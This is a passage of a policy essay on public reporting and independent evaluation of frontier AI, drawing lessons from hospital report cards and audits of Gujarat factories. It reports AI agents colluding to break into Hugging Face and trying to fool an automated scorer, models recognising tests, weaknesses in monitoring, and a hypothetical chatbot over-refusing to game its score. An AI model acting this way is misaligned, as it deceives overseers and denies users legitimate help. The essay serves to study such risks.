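The wider evidence on hospitals is more favourable. Campanella and colleagues combined ten studies and found that the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with public reporting, although results varied considerably between studies. About half of the 27 studies in their full review compared the same hospitals before and after publication, so improvements already under way could be mistaken for effects of publication. In Cleveland, for example, death rates for most of the conditions studied fell after hospitals' results became public, but a later study found no significant difference between the rates of decline in Cleveland and the rest of Ohio.

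Ontario's experience is awkward for supporters of publication. The province first gave hospitals confidential reports on their bypass surgery results, and the adjusted death rate fell by 29 per cent compared with the years before any reporting. It did not fall further when the reports became public in 1999, perhaps because hospitals had already made the easiest improvements. But the case suggests that much of the benefit can come from measuring results and showing them to the people responsible, without publishing them.

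Few patients seem to have used the published figures. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of public reporting in British heart surgery, notes that patients do not generally rely on such data when making decisions. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a survey in which cardiologists, after two decades of public reporting, said they did not discuss the scores with patients. Yet the figures could have helped, since New York patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data* cites reviews suggesting that publication prompts hospitals to change, but describes its effects on patients' choices and health as uncertain.

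### Would it work for AI?

These cases suggest that publication works best when the measure is simple and allows comparison, readers can act on it, and the results are hard to game. AI assessments meet these conditions unevenly.

Los Angeles diners only had to read a letter grade. Pennsylvania's report cards were nearly as simple. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* explains that they showed whether a surgeon's death rate was higher than, lower than or about as expected. An AI system with one narrow job could have a similarly simple measure. For example, an evaluator could put the same 2,000 questions to every pharmacy chatbot and publish the share of dangerous answers, with a separate figure for children's doses.

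Frontier models are much harder to grade than restaurants. They do many jobs, and there are no settled measures of the most serious risks, so a letter grade would largely reflect the evaluator's judgement. Restaurant inspectors have far more settled criteria. In Los Angeles, for example, they deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches and five for badly washed cutlery. Inspectors in New York still disagreed with each other, and evaluators judging whether a model is deceptive will probably disagree more.

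Leslie himself warned against copying restaurant grades everywhere. He gave the example of American health plans, where one customer wants the lowest price and another wants the best care at any price, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to both (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). A bank and a children's charity would likewise want to know different things about the same AI model.

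The measure also has to stay the same long enough to show a trend. New chemicals and industries made it hard to follow toxic releases over time, and a new scoring rule changed hygiene scores more than the cards did. If evaluators replaced their tests with each generation of models, readers could not tell whether the models had become safer or the tests easier.

Readers' ability to act varies just as much. Diners can choose another restaurant, but a person having a heart attack cannot compare surgeons. People who live near a chemical plant cannot easily move, though they can complain. During the register's first 26 years, toxic releases fell everywhere, but much further in high-income areas, perhaps because wealthier residents could put more pressure on companies.

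Businesses that buy AI models can act on a published finding if they can choose another model. Patients whose hospital has chosen a model for them usually cannot, and neither can bystanders such as the Philadelphia police. Publication would have to help these people by affecting the developer's reputation. This is plausible because a small number of well-known companies make frontier models and journalists follow them closely. Surgeons responded to publication even though few patients read the figures, but some did so by avoiding the patients who most needed help.

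The greatest weakness of AI assessments is that they can be gamed. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in use. The model can also cheat on its own, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face break-in.

The surgeons' tactic would work for a chatbot too. Dosewell's developer could make it refuse every question about children's doses, which lead to most of its dangerous answers. The published failure rate would fall from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but parents would have to guess the dose or ask somewhere else. If they used a worse source, children would be less safe even though Dosewell's score had improved.

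Dranove and colleagues suggest discouraging this in medicine by reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. An evaluator could do the same for Dosewell by reporting on all 2,000 questions and listing the refusals next to the dangerous answers. Parents would then see that the chatbot had become safer only by refusing to help them.

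## What makes an assessment independent?

An assessment's independence depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator can examine, who controls the report's text, and what happens to an evaluator who reports problems. The laboratory that tested Dosewell could be separate from the chatbot's developer and still not be independent. The developer might have picked it for its leniency, paid its fee, given it a more careful version of the chatbot than customers use, edited its report, and threatened to sue if the pharmacists complained. Each of these would weaken a pass, and some would make it worthless.

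### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The best evidence on how auditors are selected and paid comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

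In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the third-party audit system was "largely corrupted". Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

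With the regulator's agreement, the researchers changed the arrangement for two years at 233 of 473 plants, which they chose at random. At those plants:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning the plant;
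- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The colleges also took readings at some of the other plants, so the researchers could check the accuracy of auditors under the old arrangement. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

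The new arrangement reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors moving to plants with better terms. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest.

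Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Without the repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with repeat readings. False reporting continued under the full package. Auditors placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent.

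The lesson applies only partly to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney, and a second laboratory could repeat 400 of Dosewell's 2,000 questions, but a repeat test would be a weaker check on a judgement about whether a frontier model is deceptive. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, and the public did not receive the reports. The experiment therefore shows that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more truthful, but it does not show that publishing the reports would have reduced pollution.

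Frontier AI in 2026 resembles Gujarat before the experiment. Developers choose their evaluators, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators' funding comes from philanthropy and from the developers. Auditors in other fields often treat 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees as the most that one client should provide. That limit would be hard to meet with so few clients, since an evaluator paid equally by five developers would get 20 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of funding, such as insurers, large customers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator, but do not choose between them. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an audit is too lenient.

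Evaluators have also set conditions for themselves. METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard requires that payment not depend on results and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. By September 2026 the forum had added minimum conditions for assessments inside a developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that these include full editorial control for the evaluator and no significant commercial ties to the developer. Such conditions limit the influence of money, but the developer can still choose whom to invite.

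The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, fund them through industry fees, and act as a neutral go-between in assigning them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own auditors. This comes close to the Gujarat design, which paid auditors from a central pool and assigned them to plants. But the law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, whereas the clearinghouse's fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out.

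The clearinghouse would also need an equivalent of the colleges' repeat readings. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What the evaluator can examine

An honest evaluator who has too little access can still give a misleading answer. If Dosewell's laboratory could only type in questions, as a customer would, it could count the dangerous answers but couldn't tell whether it had tested the same version that customers use. Evaluators call this limited access "black-box access". Deeper access can include a model's written reasoning, its internal workings, the data used to train it and the developer's records.

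Evaluators also need enough time to test a model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for a test and often had only days. Developers sometimes updated a model during testing, which made the earlier results useless. Access has since improved in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

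Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot create well-founded trust by publishing more and letting everyone judge. Developers would still withhold trade secrets and details useful to attackers, and much of the rest would mean little without expert interpretation. Testing the public product would not supply all the missing information, because developers use some of their models only internally.

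Their alternative is frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts examine confidential material, check the developer's claims against it and publish their conclusions. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but store the underlying model carelessly. A thief who copied the model could then run it without the chatbot's safeguards.

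This would shift the public's trust from the developer to the auditor, so the auditor's independence would matter much more. It would only partly address Cotra's complaint, which was about judgements that nobody else can inspect. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if developers commissioned more. That is a reason to read the proposal with some care, but it doesn't affect the argument about confidential details.

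Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could say | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box testing of one system | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack." | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
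| 2. Moderate | Months; some view of the model's workings, internal documents, staff interviews | "We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure." | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions | "We can see every major training run, and computing records show no hidden ones above the agreed size." | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
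| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | "The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

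At the first two levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. These audits can catch carelessness, and a second-level audit can also catch a company that reports only its best test results, but a company determined to deceive the auditor could pass either one. A member of the public who reads that a developer has been "independently audited" needs to know the level to tell whether the auditor ruled out fraud or only found no obvious faults.

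### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. They can test live systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare what they learn from each. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is often the only way to judge risks from a developer's own use of AI. A company's monitoring may look sound on paper but fail because of how two internal systems interact. Having evaluators work on site can also be safer for the developer than giving them remote access, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

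METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The employee found several that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. METR thought another would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

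The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to work out how its agents had behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although they had seemed to want the answers to their test. That is a more worrying motive, because it suggests an interest in deceiving whatever checks the agents' work.

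| | Anthropic pilot | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| When | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Staff | One person from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days |
| Access | Part of the live monitoring system | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts; staff who answered questions |
| Main limits | Left most internal activity unexamined; no firm commitment to a follow-up | Mostly covered one week of events; no way to question the model involved or examine infrastructure data directly |
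| Publication | Findings appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which did not need the companies' approval | A separate report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The Anthropic pilot was better placed to prevent harm because METR was looking for faults before anyone had exploited them. But the pilot's public account does not mention whether Anthropic's staff responded properly when the monitoring raised an alarm, and monitoring is of little use if nobody follows up.

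The OpenAI investigation had more people, but far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators could pursue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked only for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain how OpenAI's agents behaved that week, but could not determine whether the company had fixed the problem.

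OpenAI gave way on some points. It let the visit grow from two days to six and supplied more transcripts when the investigators found gaps. It also used their assessment in its own analysis of the incident. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

In all these cases the developer had to agree before anyone could look. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be keener to invite evaluators when they expect a good result. They recommend continuous assessments, in which the evaluator can see any relevant information unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. US nuclear regulators already do something similar, keeping at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company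 to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

Evaluators who work permanently at a developer's offices may become reluctant to embarrass the engineers they see every day. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues based elsewhere review their findings. Both remedies require extra staff, and rotating evaluators loses some of the knowledge that made them useful.

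### Control of the text

Before Wijk and colleagues began investigating the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agreed that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

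*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* does not fully meet the requirement that the evaluator can publish unfavourable results. The investigators could publish unfavourable details that were not already public only because OpenAI chose not to remove them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader was right about those terms but too harsh on the investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, disclosed the terms and limits of their work, and published 91 pages about an embarrassing failure, compared with OpenAI's own 37.

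The *Frontier Risk Report* came closer because it did not need approval from any of the four companies, but METR left out some supporting details without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but would not let them remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss a weaker arrangement, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would distort what the public sees. If ten developers took part and four blocked bad reports, the public would read six favourable ones. In the version they describe, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the other four assessments. A careful reader might guess why the findings were missing, but most people would not know to look.

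### Protection from retaliation

Evaluators may also hold back because they fear that a developer could sue them, suspend their accounts or refuse to work with them again. Some useful tests require evaluators to break a developer's rules. For example, to check whether a company notices people misusing its chatbot, an evaluator has to misuse it while appearing to be an ordinary user. If the company knows who the evaluator is and makes an exception, the test shows very little.

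The usual remedy for legal threats is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith testing within agreed limits. Individual evaluators also need protection. Charnock and colleagues want them to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without being punished by the developer or by their own employer, which may fear losing its access. A waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the developer removes the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

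None of these protections obliges a developer to invite the evaluator back. The LessWrong reader pointed out that OpenAI could punish METR or Redwood Research by refusing future access or withdrawing free use of its models. No court would treat a failure to invite an evaluator back as retaliation. A legal duty to undergo assessment would reduce this power, but a developer that could still choose its evaluator might replace a critical one. Removing the power altogether would also require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, as in Gujarat or the proposed clearinghouse.

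### Can so small a field be independent?

Critics can object that contracts cannot fix the shortage of outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. METR conducted the pilot at Anthropic, took part in both assessments inside OpenAI, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. Because its work depends so heavily on these two companies, METR has a lot to lose if either one stops cooperating.

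The field also has close ties to the companies it examines, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit. They would let other team members take part if they disclosed their shares, because a complete ban would leave too few qualified people.

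Evaluators can reply that their reputations depend on being believed, and that METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies. This is evidence of independence, but incomplete, because readers cannot see which criticisms an evaluator softened or never pursued. Dependence on access can affect a report even when everyone is honest, because an evaluator may give a developer the benefit of the doubt on a close question without noticing that access influenced the decision.

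The objection is a good reason not to treat today's voluntary assessments as equivalent to legally required audits. The assessments still have value, since the outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI found faults that the companies had missed. The weakness would also shrink if the field grew. Accounting and computer security firms already have many trained auditors, who could work with AI specialists. A larger field would make it easier to replace an evaluator who had become too close to a company, but it would also help developers find a lenient one, unless somebody else chose the evaluator.

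### Do government evaluators do better?

Government evaluators are clearly more financially independent than private ones, because taxpayers fund them and they do not need repeat business from developers. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than the private evaluators. The institute and its US counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

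Government testers' access to AI systems is less secure than their funding. Anthropic was able to decline a British test in 2026 because participation was voluntary. A government that relies on developers' invitations has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them. It may also have other motives. For instance, an army that badly wants a new AI system may not welcome a finding that delays it.

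Governments also control what their evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues describe public reports on government tests as uncommon and limited, although the British institute shares more than most.

Developers cannot easily punish the civil servants who test their systems, but politicians can cut the testers' budgets, replace their leaders or give them new priorities. The White House's recent involvement in the US testing centre has made this a practical concern. Joint testing by several countries might help, since no single government could then suppress the result unnoticed. Singapore, Japan, Britain, five other countries and the European Commission announced a joint test of AI agents in July 2025.

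The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing partly because it expects federal agencies to become less independent. It cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. But the proposed clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who could not pressure the auditors directly might still influence the officials who accredit auditors and decide which companies they examine.

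## Can anyone yet find an AI system safe?

An evaluator can find one version of an AI system safe enough for a narrow use, once somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. But no evaluator, even a fully independent one with full access from the developer, can yet find a frontier model safe in general. This is partly a scientific problem and partly because people use the word "safe" to mean three different things.

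### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose Dosewell's developer corrects the chatbot's answers about children's doses, and the laboratory tests the new version on 3,000 fresh questions. This time the pharmacists find no dangerous answers. Someone who now calls Dosewell safe could mean any of these:

| Statement | For Dosewell | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| We found no dangerous behaviour | None of the 3,000 answers was dangerous | The evaluator who ran the test |
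| The risk is below a stated level | Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous | An evaluator who can show that the test resembles real use |
| The system is acceptable for a stated use | The pharmacy chain may let it advise customers | A regulator, or whoever is answerable for the use |

Developers who call a model safer often mean only that it did better on tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Such a claim is hard to dispute, but it covers only what happened in the test.

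Tests can show that an AI system is dangerous much more conclusively than they can show that it is safe. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, a model that completes a dangerous task certainly has the ability to do it. If the model fails, a more skilful evaluator might still have got it to succeed.

The third statement is a value judgement. One dangerous answer in 1,000 might be tolerable for questions about sunscreen but not for questions about insulin. It also matters whether customers would otherwise ask a pharmacist or guess. The laboratory's pharmacists can recognise a dangerous answer, but they have no special authority to decide how many such answers are acceptable in exchange for convenience.

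In older industries, someone other than the assessor usually decides what counts as safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how separate US agencies set safety requirements for cars, medical devices and workplace robots. Certification can then be a factual matter. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". Dosewell's laboratory set its own 3 per cent threshold, so its original pass included a value judgement that customers could easily have mistaken for a measurement.

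### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The second statement, that the risk is below some level, takes a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that Dosewell gives a dangerous answer to a randomly chosen question. The chance of a harmless answer is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the trials are independent. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

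(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1 in 1,000.

If Dosewell answers a million questions a day, it could still give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily despite its perfect score. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one dangerous answer in a million would take 3 million clean tests. At a minute per answer, one pharmacist would need about 25 years of full-time work to judge them.

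The upper limit is also higher for any smaller group of customers. If 300 of the 3,000 questions were about children, the upper limit for those questions is 1 per cent, ten times the overall figure.

### Tests that differ from real use

This calculation requires independent trials that represent how people will use the system. Suppose the laboratory had produced its 3,000 questions by rewording 30 originals 100 times each. If Dosewell gets either all 100 versions of a question right or all 100 wrong, the laboratory has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

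Representative trials are harder to arrange. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should withstand one at 30, because physics relates the force of impact to the deceleration. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does.

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three of which are dangerous and happen to contain the word "help". A toy that had learned to refuse any request containing that word would get a perfect score, but it might still comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no test, whatever its size, can currently show how such a model will behave in future.

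Testers can estimate how often a system with one narrow job will fail. A pharmacy chain, for example, could test Dosewell on a random sample of last month's questions and estimate its failure rate on the rest, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without a theory of why people vote. But the estimate holds only while customers keep asking similar questions. According to the lab Future Ethics, the US standards agency NIST made a related distinction in a February 2026 report, separating accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy more generally, and asked evaluators to disclose their statistical assumptions.

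People who want to misuse a model also look for wording that gets past its safeguards, and they can share whatever works. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary conversations may then occur whenever someone pastes in the right text. Nobody can draw a random sample of what people will ask a frontier model next year, given its enormous variety of uses.

The software around a model matters too. OpenAI notes that this "harness" can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A result may no longer hold once a customer connects the same model to different tools.

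### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because it can often detect that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

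These models were told to look for tests, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what the same models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The scores also do not show whether a model would behave differently after recognising a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that models' behaviour changes little when they state in their reasoning that they are in a test.

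Estimates of how often models mention tests also differ widely:

- Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments, according to Li and colleagues. They also report that, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training.
- In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.
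- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rate in its own tests as extremely low, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

A test can be useless if the model often mentions that it is being tested, but rare mentions are only mildly reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. That refusal was more useful than a pass would have been, and the public should be able to hear about such refusals.

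Tests can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. It may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the 3/*n* limit but does not narrow the gap between how the model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use.

Evaluators have partial remedies. Apollo Research (2026) argues for deeper access, including to models' internal workings. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning, although the AI policy institute IAPS warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text. Li and colleagues recommend reporting test results together with how easily models recognise the test. Readers could then see how much to discount a good score.

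### Publish the evidence first

In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some training to improve safety, many people discussed having outsiders verify developers' safety commitments. Cotra thought this was premature. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong and an accepted method of checking it. She argued that evaluators have neither for the risk of people losing control of AI.

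Developers' claims about this risk are too general to confirm or refute, and no developer's public claims cover all the important questions. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even for the coming months, because AI systems that improve other AI systems might suddenly become far more capable.

Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could disagree with their judgements. She expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set standards. And readers could tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones.

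The last of these matters most for the public's right to know. A lenient evaluator can write "we found no serious problems" as easily as a rigorous one, but would find it much harder to produce evidence that satisfied other specialists. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz complains that outsiders could not reproduce or verify the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026.

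Publishing everything would also make tests easier to game, because developers and their systems learn what evaluators look for, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology warns. Evaluators may therefore need to keep some test questions secret. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. She and her fellow investigators of the Hugging Face break-in described their methods but did not publish their prompts.

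The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning now that leading developers have promised outsiders access to their operations. An announcement that evaluators spent three weeks in a developer's offices is no more informative than the notice that a laboratory had tested Dosewell. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone is claiming, what the evaluators tested, and whether the two match. They show how people use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

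Apollo Research is more willing to start from developers' claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify them and report the results publicly. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under control:

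1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims are specific enough to be proven false, which addresses part of Cotra's complaint. A single attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but proving it would require monitoring that misses nothing. In 2026, outside testers found weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing the second claim has the same weakness as any other test that a model might recognise.

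Another risk is that evaluators will examine only the claims a developer chooses to make. The UK AI Security Institute says one advantage of independent evaluators is that they have no conflict of interest when choosing which risks to examine. Apollo's list is a good way to organise evidence about loss of control, but Cotra is right that nobody can yet use that evidence to reliably judge a system safe.

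### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with the main claim and breaks it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Dosewell's developer might claim that the chatbot is safe enough to advise adults on medicines sold without a prescription, because:

- dangerous answers are rarer than 1 in 1,000;
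- the test questions resemble those that customers ask;
- the chatbot sends questions about children to a pharmacist;
- staff would notice a rise in dangerous answers within a day.

A critic can challenge each claim separately. The 3,000 clean tests support the first claim only if the second is true. A score would leave out the other two, which concern safeguards outside the chatbot's answers. Such safeguards matter for frontier models too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model.

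Developers' reports have often lacked this connecting argument. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though their models often seemed to score high on tests of dangerous abilities. A safety case would at least make it clear when that explanation is missing.

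Outsiders can check such an argument. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For the review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It tried to show where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

But a safety case cannot replace evidence that nobody has. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify assumptions that AI evaluations rely on. For example, evaluators assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that test tasks are good substitutes for real ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, but concede that many cannot currently be justified well.

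A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If four claims rely on tests that the model may have recognised as tests, they can all fail together. The argument does not settle how much risk is acceptable, either.

### Verdicts that evaluators can defend

The best reply to Cotra's argument is that it concerns the risk that is hardest to evaluate. Evaluators can already investigate narrower questions, such as whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' published tests of chemical and biological risks with a reporting standard called STREAM, so outsiders have a basis for comparing and criticising them.

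Another method is what Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call a human uplift study, which measures how much access to AI improves people's performance. In a randomised version, evaluators might give half the volunteers an AI model, leave the other half with ordinary internet access, and compare how well each group completes a harmless laboratory task to see how much the model helped. Volunteers' requests for help probably resemble real use more than benchmark questions do, though a model might still detect that it is being tested.

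The result would still be limited. A model that did not measurably help 100 beginners with a substitute task might help an expert with a real one, and a small study could miss a small effect. But a finding with these limits is much more useful than none, because officials and the public would learn about a particular danger and another evaluator could repeat the study.

A defensible verdict is a dated claim about a named version, a stated use and a stated risk. For Dosewell, the laboratory could write:

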